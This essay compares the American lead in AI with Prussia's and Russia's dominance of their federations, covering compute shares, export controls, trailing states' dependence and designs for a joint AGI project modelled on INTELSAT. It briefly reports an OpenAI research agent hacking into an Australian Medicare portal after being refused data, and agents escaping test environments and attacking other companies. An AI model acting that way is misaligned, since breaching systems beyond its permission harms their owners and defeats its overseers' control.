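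China leads the United States in AI researchers and patents. Chinese organisations employ about 37% of the world's top AI researchers and American ones 32%, and China accounts for nearly 70% of recent AI patents, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. *How Nvidia, Huang fit into US-China AI race*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that the Lowy Institute puts the United States ahead in every AI field except human resources.

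### Seven weeks at the top

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than fifty standard AI tests, or benchmarks, into one score per model. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, the lead changed 17 times. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead after GPT-4's, at just over three months.

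These figures include cases where a company replaced its own leading model. Globaia, an educational website that uses Epoch's data, counts 12 changes between companies since March 2023. If the two counts use the same scores, at least five of the 17 changes were within the same company. A company therefore typically stays at the top for longer than seven weeks, though still for a short time compared with GPT-4's year.

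The ranking also depends on the index. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked the model second on its own separate index.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, aren't far behind. Since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's index, a gap Epoch compares to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this estimate and the lag of six and a half months partly describe the same systems. The two figures differ because a lag in months depends on which tests and models are compared.

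The gap may be wider in practice than on the index. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise a model for particular benchmarks, which makes it look more capable than it is, and sees some evidence of this among open-weight models. Their index scores seem to overstate their ability in cyber security, for example. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), an investor's summary of public reports, describes a joint American and British assessment that found Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the newest American models.

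### Why a score isn't a share of power

In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, the economist Brad DeLong infers from the index that AI is no longer a winner-take-all business, citing a drop in the top model's lead over the rest from 26% to 6%. The conclusion may be right, but the percentages are hard to interpret because the index has no natural zero. Adding 100 points to every score would shrink the percentage gap without changing any model.

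Arena, which ranks models by which of two answers people prefer, also doesn't measure how much of the world's AI work each country does. In March 2026 the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464, a gap that Heffernan gives as 2.7%. By the standard formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time.

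Suppose two countries have equally good models, but one can run seven million copies at once and the other one million. Their models get the same score on every benchmark, but the first country can do seven times as much research, programming or surveillance. If its model is also slightly better, its advantage is even larger. Compute, revenue and deployment (how widely people use the systems) come closer to measuring this advantage than benchmark scores do.

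| Measure | China compared with the United States | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute received since 2022 | About one-seventh | Epoch AI |
| Compute for training models | About one-sixteenth | Heffernan |
| AI revenue | Six leading Chinese firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together | Epoch AI |
| Largest technology companies' capital spending, 2026 | $102 billion against $764 billion | Heffernan |
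| Users of a leading chatbot | ByteDance's has 380 million a month, ChatGPT more than twice as many a week | 80,000 Hours |
| Best models | About six and a half months behind | 80,000 Hours |

Revenue understates the influence of Chinese models, because companies give many of them away and people around the world build on them. Compute figures usually measure chips' peak operations per second, but AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, also depend on memory and fast connections between chips.

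When Epoch adjusted for this, Nvidia's newest chip family, Blackwell, supplied about 73% of the world's capacity for running agents but only 50% of its peak compute, as the Russian trade article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports. Most chips that China buys legally are weaker designs that comply with American export controls, so China's share of this capacity is probably below its 10% share of compute. The adjusted figures are theoretical, and in a test with Kimi K3, one Blackwell system handled only about half the predicted work.

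Developers are harder to compare by compute, because those with the best models often don't own the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI also finds that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading developers, though their share is growing. If together they use less than half of AI compute, none of them can have a majority.

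### Measured against Prussia and Russia

The United States has 72% of compute, which makes it more dominant by that measure than Prussia was in Germany, with three-fifths of the population, or Russia was in the Soviet Union, with a bare majority. It leads the next largest country by about 62 percentage points, while Prussia led Bavaria by 48. If compute were the only source of strength, no coalition of the other countries could match the United States.

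AI's leader most resembles Prussia in chips and money, where its advantage is large and the rest of the world is divided. The resemblance is weaker in three respects.

First, Prussia's share was stable, rising by less than two points in four decades, while the American share of new compute rose by at least 15 points in about two years. A lead in compute also has to be rebuilt constantly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, about 60% of AI compute ever sold is less than a year old, and about 84% less than two years old. A country that stopped buying chips would quickly lose most of its share, and one that could suddenly make good chips in large numbers would quickly gain share, whereas the population of a state like Bavaria could not have changed that fast.

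Second, the king of Prussia commanded its soldiers, and its 17 votes in the Bundesrat had to be cast as a block. By contrast, most American compute belongs to rival companies that decide separately how to use it. In this respect the United States looks more like Holland, which paid most of the Dutch Republic's budget but whose towns sometimes opposed each other. The US government could change that by taking control of the companies' data centres in an emergency, but it hasn't done so.

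Third, an AI model is much easier to copy than an army. Prussia's neighbours couldn't download its regiments four months after it raised them.

The United States resembles the Russian republic (RSFSR) less closely. Each has had most of an important resource on its territory, without its government owning most of it or directing its everyday use. But the American government has much more control over its main resource than the RSFSR had before 1990, because it can decide which foreign buyers may have advanced chips, while the RSFSR had no say in the price of its oil.

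No AI developer dominates the field the way Prussia and Russia dominated their federations. Prussia was the largest German state throughout the Empire's history, while the company with the best AI model in January may be second or third by summer. If anyone dominates AI development, it is the American companies as a group.

### Could a small lead become a large one?

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, argues that the country leading in AI might come to produce more than 99% of the world's output without conquering anyone. He calls the argument speculative and tentative. It depends on growth speeding up as an economy gets larger, so that the economy that starts ahead also grows faster and the gap widens. If two economies both grew at a steady 3%, the larger one would stay larger by the same proportion.

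Advanced AI might cause this second kind of growth because it could do people's work. A larger economy could build more AI workers, which would make it grow faster. In the invented example below, an economy doubles in ten years, doubles again in five, then in two and a half, and so on. The follower takes the same path one year later.

| Years since the leader started | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share of the total |
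|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.0 | 51% |
| 15 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 55% |
| 19 | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| 19.9 | 200 | 18 | 92% |
| 19.99 | 2,000 | 20 | 99% |

The follower is never more than a year behind, but by the end a one-year lead is enormous. No real economy could complete this series, because it would run short of energy, materials or land. The leader's advantage therefore depends on how long growth accelerates before reaching those limits. If the acceleration stops at year 15, the leader has gained very little.

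Davidson also thinks the leader would pull away only if it tried hard to. An ordinary company with a superior model would want to sell it abroad, and foreign customers could use it to catch up. The leader's government would have to stop leaks and either prevent those sales or capture most of the profit. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replied that leaks would mostly stop once AI systems did the research, since no human employees would know the secrets. On that view, even a small country could outgrow the rest if it had a long enough head start and faced no attack or strict trade embargo. But if software progress then reached its limit while new factories still took years to build, trailing countries might obtain equally good AI in time to compete.

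In a faster version of the argument, a developer with a better AI model could use it to build the next one sooner, then repeat the process. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, in World Commerce Review, explains that whether progress keeps accelerating depends on whether self-improvement outpaces diminishing returns as new ideas become harder to find.

Suppose doubling a model's efficiency also doubles the research effort available, and each doubling of effort produces *r* further doublings of efficiency. An initial doubling then leads to a total of 1 + *r* + *r*² + ... doublings. If *r* is 0.5, the total is two doublings, a fourfold gain, and the process fades out. If *r* is 0.8, the total is five doublings, a 32-fold gain. If *r* is 1 or more, the total has no limit. So even a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself could turn a small lead into a considerable one if rivals couldn't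 copy the gains.

AI systems already do some of the work of building AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* traces the change from people writing code in 2021–23 to agents that write and edit code on their own, sometimes whole files at a time. But writing code is only part of research, and the parts AI does best may be the easiest ones. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks low-hanging apples. The robot can clear the lower branches quickly and still be little help with the upper ones, in which case early gains would be a poor guide to later ones.

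An experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fits this picture. It used a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR estimated, very roughly, that each further 1% improvement took people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. It then gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000, enough to buy about a 4% improvement from people at that price. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the models made only small contributions. The test was hard because they started from the contest's March 2026 record, after people had found the easy improvements. Newer models may also do better.

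Two METR researchers have since worked with seven other economists on models of how AI might speed up its own development. In their July note for METR (2026), they still treat whether to expect an acceleration as an open question. The lead on Epoch's index has changed often, which is some evidence against a strong effect so far. If having the best model gave a developer a decisive advantage in building the next one, the lead should have changed less often. This is weaker evidence about the future, since the leading models of 2024 could do much less research than those of 2026.

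A developer can also extend its lead with money, without self-improving AI. More customers let it afford more chips, which help it train better models and win still more customers. This is how OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their compute faster than the world's total has grown. Epoch expects that to become harder within a few years, once the top developers use so much of the world's compute that they can grow only as fast as the world makes chips.

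Among states, the US has increased its lead in compute, but its lead in models hasn't grown to match. Heffernan reports on an Institute for Progress analysis, which implies that a sixteenfold advantage in training compute should produce a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is about half that. The institute attributes the difference to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. China's embassy called such accusations against the Chinese developer Moonshot entirely unfounded. If the institute is right, American companies could roughly double their lead without any new breakthrough by preventing others from distilling their models.

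## How do trailing states and developers depend on the leader?

Unlike the smaller German states and the Soviet republics, which had votes in their federations, Australia, France and Malaysia have no vote on American AI policy because they share no legislature with the United States. The comparison with the two federations therefore has to be about the means of control outside the Bundesrat, such as Prussia's army, its money and the administrative orders that other states had to follow.

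The four tests of real autonomy still make sense here, since a country can lose control of its offices or its budget without joining a union. But a government that is behind in AI depends on both the leading state, which can forbid exports, and the leading developers, which can withdraw a product. The state and the developers often disagree, whereas the king of Prussia and the German emperor were the same person.

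### Running one's own affairs

Most governments come to depend on foreign AI by buying it. In 2025 Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs put a search tool on its website that uses an OpenAI model to summarise its policies. The department was also testing Microsoft's Copilot, and the government's secure AI environment runs on Microsoft's cloud, according to iTnews' *Veterans' Affairs trials AI-enabled search*. In a German newspaper commentary, *Europa ist den USA ausgeliefert, das darf nicht sein*, Föderl-Schmid writes that American firms own 80% of the cloud services used in Europe. She asks what would happen if Washington ordered Microsoft to switch some off.

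Some of the smallest German states made a similar choice when they handed administrative work to Prussia. The Australian search tool would be easier to give up, because it only summarises published pages and has no access to internal systems. If it vanished, people would find the department through Google, as about 90% of them already did. Cloud services are harder to give up because they hold an agency's records and run its daily work.

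Australia also has the best-documented case of a foreign developer's AI breaking into a government's systems. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from documents tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. There it read parts of internal program files and settings. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

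OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August but didn't tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed an address where the public can report security flaws. The agency that runs Medicare noticed the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September. OpenAI's delay of at least 29 days was therefore longer than the government's nine. Nobody in Australia seems to have noticed the breach in the twelve weeks before the email. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that it might not have come to light without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

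Changing suppliers wouldn't have prevented the breach, because the Medicare portal wasn't using OpenAI's agent. Australia depended on OpenAI to learn what had happened on its own servers. The nearest Soviet parallel is the security police, which answered to Moscow in every republic. But the police acted on orders, whereas OpenAI says the breach was an accident.

Australia also had remedies that no Soviet republic had. It took the portal offline and questioned the company in public. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Kwon apologised at the hearing, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. The government is considering mandatory reporting of such incidents and plans AI laws for 2027. But it also wants American AI companies to invest in Australia, which may make it reluctant to press them hard.

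### Refusing or altering a decision

On 12 June 2026, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the directive barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees, from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company switched both off for everyone to be sure of complying. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

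The government was apparently worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had uncovered only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Two weeks later the Commerce Department let "trusted partners", more than 100 American companies and institutions, use Mythos 5 again, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies*. European governments had no part in either decision. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes a European Commission spokesman as saying that such measures must "not be discriminatory against partners".

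Allies have fared better in other decisions about access. Mythos and OpenAI's Astra models can find exploitable weaknesses in software, so their developers restrict who may use them for that purpose.

| Model | Documented access outside the United States |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, June 2026 | Organisations in more than 15 countries, including France, Germany, Japan, India and Australia, plus NATO and the EU's cyber agency, ENISA |
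| Claude Mythos 5, after 26 June 2026 | None in the first group that Washington approved |
| OpenAI's cyber models | A NATO agency, ENISA, the French, German and Polish cyber agencies, and a Ukrainian ministry |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, cyber safeguards off | Britain's AI Security Institute, for testing |

The Mythos Preview list comes from Hindustan Times' *India joins global cyber elite as Anthropic expands ultra-powerful 'Mythos' AI*, which relays reporting from the Financial Times. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists the recipients of its cyber models but doesn't name the models, so it isn't clear how many of these allies have Astra's full capabilities. Britain's access is clearer because AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests with the safeguards disabled. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports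 that OpenAI has also made a separate version of Astra for cyber work.

These grants look a little like the reserved rights that Bismarck gave the southern states in 1870. Each ally gets its own terms, and none has much reason to complain on behalf of those left out. But Berlin couldn't take away Bavaria's right to tax beer without Bavaria's consent, while an ally can lose access to a model in a single evening. Still, the June order also cut off Anthropic's American customers, so Washington can't freely withdraw access without hurting companies at home.

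Chip controls are more lasting. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export control office, issued a rule which it says is meant to stop restricted countries from getting around limits on chip shipments by renting the chips remotely (BIS, 2026). Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, now needs an American licence if they know the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies from China or certain other countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The threshold is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

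The rule also covers chips that have already left the United States. A foreign data centre that starts renting enough of its existing chips to such a customer needs American permission (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence or risk losing future supplies.

An American office now sets the customer checks that a Malaysian data centre must carry out, much as Prussia's War Ministry set the standard for the other German armies. But the German states had accepted the emperor's command by treaty, and he could enforce it with troops. Malaysia never agreed to the American rule, and the penalty for breaking it is mainly commercial. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't ban American chips in allied data centres.

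Other countries have sometimes helped to change American policy. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. Allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. Industry had protested too, with loud objections from Nvidia, so we can't tell how much the allies contributed.

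They have even less influence over what Washington settles with Beijing. Axios reported that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 on a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI. No other state takes part. Mill feared this situation in a union with two dominant members, but so far the two countries have only agreed to talk, and nothing in the agreement binds Australia or France.

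### Money and staff

A trailing state that can fund a national AI programme may still need the leader's permission to buy chips. In May 2025, for example, the United Arab Emirates agreed with the United States to build a huge data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and promised in return to finance American data centres at least as large as its own. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department let the Emirati company G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, subject to security and reporting conditions.

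Soviet republics needed Moscow's permission to borrow, much as the United Arab Emirates needs Washington's permission to buy chips. But Moscow also controlled the republics' revenue, while the Emirates is spending its own oil money on a deal it wanted. If Washington refused it the chips, the Emirates could still spend the money on something else.

The November rule also affects who owns the data centres. About 40 countries already needed licences for advanced chips, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and the rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. In these five, companies with American headquarters are exempt as long as someone reports the shipments, so an American company in Malaysia can buy chips without the licence a Malaysian company would need.

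This gives American owners an advantage, and a country can end up hosting a lot of computing power without deciding how it is used. Soviet Ukraine was in the same position with its steelworks, but its government couldn't refuse them. Malaysia can tax a data centre, refuse it electricity or make it report what it is doing, and its trade minister has said that data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

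Skilled people also tend to move towards the leader. *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026) argues that researchers follow the highest salaries and most ambitious laboratories, which European companies struggle to match. An ambitious Ukrainian engineer might have gone to Moscow for much the same reasons. The June directive showed one risk of moving when it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from models that some of them had presumably helped to build.

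The Soviet comparison does not hold for political appointments. Moscow chose the republics' leaders, but Washington doesn't choose the Australian cabinet or the European Commission, so these governments can decide for themselves when to use whatever powers they have.

### Leaving

Switching from one American developer to another protects a foreign customer from the first company's decisions, but not from the US government's. According to LB.ua's *Влада США дозволила Anthropic надати доступ до потужної ШІ-моделі Mythos 5* (2026), which relays Reuters, OpenAI said it was postponing the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request on the same day that Anthropic got permission to restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations. OpenAI limited access to a small group of partners whose details it had given to the authorities.

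Open-weight models are a better way to reduce this dependence, because nobody can switch off a copy that a government runs on its own machines. Chinese developers and the French company Mistral both release them. The best are close enough to the closed models that a department using them to summarise its policies could change over now and lose very little. A cyber agency would lose more, since open-weight models seem weaker at cyber tasks.

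This exit is also limited because the models still need chips, most of which American companies design, and because developers may stop giving their best models away. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen, one of several researchers whose views The Decoder collected after the June cut-off, thinks Europe therefore needs several model developers of its own. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen doubts this will be easy. He says Mistral has "fallen far behind" over the past two years, and that Europe lacks large data centres and the electricity to run them.

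A German state had to be wholly in the Empire or out of it, but a country can stop using American AI one service at a time. For example, it could use a Mistral model for letters about pensions while keeping American AI for cyber defence. Leaving in part gives the country some bargaining power even if it can't become completely independent.

### Developers that depend on other developers

Companies can lose access even faster than states can. Cursor makes a popular coding program that lets users choose among several developers' AI models. In August 2026, after SpaceX had bought Cursor, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date. SpaceX also owns xAI, a rival model developer, so OpenAI would have been supplying a competitor. Anthropic had similarly cut most of the direct access that Windsurf, another coding company, had to its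 models in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice.

Cursor had about eleven weeks' notice and could turn to other models, including its new owner's, so it is much less vulnerable than a small company built around one model. Even so, OpenAI's decision was a clear use of power that did not depend on any vote. It resembles Bismarck's threat to resign in 1880, because the stronger side could get its way just by refusing to continue. But the other German states needed a chancellor and had no alternative to Bismarck.

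In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open-weight models, for $12.93 billion. The Next Web reported a promise to keep the site open. Developers who use open-weight models to avoid depending on OpenAI or Anthropic would get many of those models from the company that also sells most of the chips they run on. Prussia similarly bought private railways that other people needed to ship their goods. But a model is cheaper to duplicate than a railway, since anyone with enough storage can copy it to another website. The purchase would become a serious problem only if Nvidia favoured its own customers and no comparable site replaced Hugging Face.

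### What the European Union can forbid

The EU has the strongest legal power over AI developers of any government outside the United States and China. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, 3% would be $1.5 billion.

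The Commission began using these powers within weeks. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026). Publishing a model openly doesn't exempt its developer from the rules for the most capable systems, so the EU also has some power over the alternatives to American models.

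On 6 November the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies didn't always know what their agents were doing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that formal investigations are possible but that requests for information always come first. Some reports in October had already mentioned an investigation, which seems premature.

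Some lawyers dispute whether the law covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. They argue that it applies only to models on the market, and the agents that attacked other companies were still in testing (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during tests but do once a model gets out and affects the EU market. The companies may well challenge that in court.

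The EU's regulatory power over AI companies gives its member states more leverage than Saxony had over Prussia outside the Bundesrat. The power is enforceable, the member states have pooled it in one office, and it applies to the companies they depend on. It also gives OpenAI a reason to improve its safeguards everywhere, since running a separate version for Europe would be inconvenient.

But while the EU can fine a company for selling an unsafe model, it can't make the company sell a safe one or fine the US Commerce Department. If the Commission shut a model out of the market, Europeans would lose access to it, just as they did in June. The EU's own cyber agency uses OpenAI's models and has found four flaws this way in software used across the EU's institutions.

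The United States can also retaliate. In June 2025 Donald Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large technology companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later, the day before the first payments were due. The case closely resembles the German dispute over stamp duties in 1880. That August Trump threatened countries that tax or regulate American technology companies with new tariffs and restrictions on chip exports. The EU, a much larger market than Canada, still went on to enforce its AI law, though it hasn't yet fined an AI developer or blocked a model.

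### Suppliers the United States needs

The American lead depends on a few companies abroad. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and TSMC uses them to make AI chips in Taiwan. South Korean companies supply much of the fast memory those chips use.

A country can have power over chip production that its share of compute doesn't reflect. Suppose that making a chip needs a design, a machine and a factory, and that each comes from a different country and is available nowhere else. If any of these countries stops supplying its part, output falls to zero, however small that country is. Each has something like a veto, as the three smaller German kingdoms together had over constitutional amendments.

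The veto is hard to use, however. If ASML stopped selling to American customers, the machines they already have would keep running until they needed repairs. ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives the US government some control over where they go. The Dutch government has also restricted exports to China, largely at American urging. TSMC could do much more damage much sooner, but North American customers provide about three-quarters of its revenue, and Taiwan relies on American weapons and support to deter China.

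Taiwan has still refused American demands. In the autumn of 2025, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, proposed that half of the chips America needs be made in the United States. Taiwan's chief negotiator said her government would not agree to an equal split. In January 2026 the two sides reached a trade agreement under which Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs. Taiwan kept its most advanced production at home for now, at a high price. The larger German states often bargained in the same way before a bill reached the Bundesrat, but they didn't have to fear an invasion if the talks went badly.

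China offers the clearest case of a trailing state making the leader back down. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already on its lists. In October China announced broad controls on rare earths, metals that chipmakers and many other industries need and that are mostly refined in China. By November each government had suspended its new measures for a year. China had a near-monopoly and was willing to use it, while most other trailing states lack at least one of these advantages.

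### Joining the leader or combining without it

The United States has organised many of these suppliers into a group of its own. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership on the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign its declaration, and India joined in February 2026. Members can expect investment and closer cooperation, and in return they help reduce the group's reliance on China.

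Pax Silica has no council that could overrule Washington, and membership gives little protection. Singapore signed in 2025, but less than a year later the United States added it to the countries that need licences for advanced chips. Under the German constitution, Prussia couldn't have singled out Württemberg like that in a matter covered by Württemberg's reserved rights. Singapore's position is closer to that of a small state with a military convention, which brings some benefits but no say over what its large partner does.

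The middle powers, countries that are wealthy or populous but well behind the two leaders in AI, could instead combine without them. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, argued for this in a speech at Davos in January 2026. He said Canada was working with other democracies on AI so that it wouldn't have to choose between dominant states and giant cloud companies. The Commission's action plan of 7 July, which Sevenard and Cook quote, calls for Europe to develop its own frontier AI and warns against relying on systems that "others can suddenly switch off."

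Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wants an "Airbus moment", meaning joint investment in models, chip design and energy-efficient computing. The example is encouraging because several European countries did build a rival to Boeing together. But Airbus began in 1970 and didn't deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003. A joint AI project would be trying to catch up with competitors that replace their best models every few months.

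Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't compete with models like Mythos and should bargain for access instead. He suggests contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. This seems more realistic for the next few years, because the trailing states already have customers, data centre sites and essential suppliers to bargain with. But a contract with Anthropic wouldn't have overridden the June directive, so the governments would also need a promise from Washington.

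Trailing states could rely more on such a promise if several governments could punish a breach together. Their combined compute is too small to match that of the United States, but the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could seriously disrupt its supply of chips. Each would lose a lot of business by doing so, and the United States could offer any of them a separate deal, as Bismarck did with the southern German states in 1870.

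## How could a joint AI project keep its largest member in check?

Allies could rely more on a promise from the United States if they owned part of the AI. Several writers have proposed that states build the most advanced systems together, with the United States supplying most of the capability. The other members might get votes, but votes would protect them only if the United States couldn't ignore the results.

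### Three designs

The oldest and most ambitious design is in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), which proposes making a single, very secure facility the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Any state could join, and members would make cloud companies stop all other large training runs. The suggested limit was 10²⁴ computing operations, about a twentieth of what was used to train GPT-4. The facility would be in a neutral country such as Singapore, so the largest member would not have the machines on its own soil. But the paper gives no voting rule and sets aside whether states would ever agree to the ban.

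Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading companies. One of his models is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and the United States gets the aircraft's capabilities first. He considers unanimity, one vote per state, and votes weighted by contribution, but thinks each could cause deadlock or leave the United States outvoted. He therefore expects the US government to consult its allies and then decide alone.

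The most detailed plan is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could buy shares and votes, while companies could buy only shares.

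| Proposal | Votes | Compute and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | If the largest member disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | No rule | One facility in a neutral country | No rule |
| US-led partnership | Allies probably have none | A shared cluster, with no fixed site | It gets its way, and allies can complain or withdraw |
| "Intelsat for AGI" | US 52%, the other eight founders 15% between them, everyone else up to 33% | Half the compute in the US, half in other founding countries, with encrypted weights split among the founders | Nothing can pass against it |

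A shared agency could also do much less than this. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes that states monitor high-risk models and report dangers across borders, partly on the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The leader would find that easier to accept, but an agency that only monitors could not stop the breaches it exposed.

### INTELSAT

Forethought modeled its plan on INTELSAT, the consortium that built the first global system of communications satellites. INTELSAT is the closest thing to a real test of such a plan, because one member had most of the technology and still agreed to share control.

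In the early 1960s the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. A 1962 law provided for a private company, COMSAT (1978), to set up a worldwide satellite system with other countries. In August 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states opened an interim agreement for signature.

Votes in Intelsat depended on each country's expected use of the system. The annex printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives 61.0% to COMSAT, which cast the American vote. Britain had 8.4%, and France and West Germany had 6.1% each. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) puts the American share at 60.1%, which looks like a mistake. Newcomers could take up to 17% of the votes, which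 would shrink everyone else's share in proportion. That would have reduced an American share of 61.0% to 50.6%, but a share of 60.1% to 49.9%, short of the majority that Forethought itself says the terms guaranteed.

COMSAT could therefore decide ordinary questions alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, also needed 12.5 percentage points from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 between them, so the United States needed some European votes. But on several urgent matters, the requirement fell to 8.5 if the members hadn't agreed after 60 days. At the original shares, those three countries could meet it exactly, so Europe could no longer block the decision. The United States had insisted on including the three in the negotiations as a counterweight to the Europeans.

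The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. Membership was still valuable. Members received satellite service, a return on their investment and free use of most inventions from the joint contracts. They could own their ground stations, and their companies got a share of the work if their bids were as good as anyone else's. They also got a promise to renegotiate.

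The United States could have paid for the satellites and built them alone. It wanted partners because it hoped to win over developing countries before the Soviet Union did, and because the alternative was probably a monopoly run by the telephone company AT&T, serving mainly rich countries. It also needed other states to host ground stations and agree on radio frequencies. According to Forethought, the US wanted control while the members chose the type of satellite but was willing to have less influence afterwards, because the most important decisions came early.

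The permanent treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971), kept that bargain when it took effect on 12 February 1973. Under its article on voting (published by JAXA, Japan's space agency), no member's governor could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the other governors shared any excess equally. Substantive decisions needed either four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, regardless of their share of the votes. On a board of 20, 17 governors could therefore overrule the United States, which needed three allies to be sure of blocking a decision.

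The interim terms would have continued until a new treaty replaced them, so the United States could have kept its majority longer by stalling. INTELSAT is therefore good evidence that a dominant member will sometimes give up control it could have kept. But by 1973 the global system already existed in the form the United States had wanted, and the US military had its own satellites outside INTELSAT.

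### Caps and double majorities

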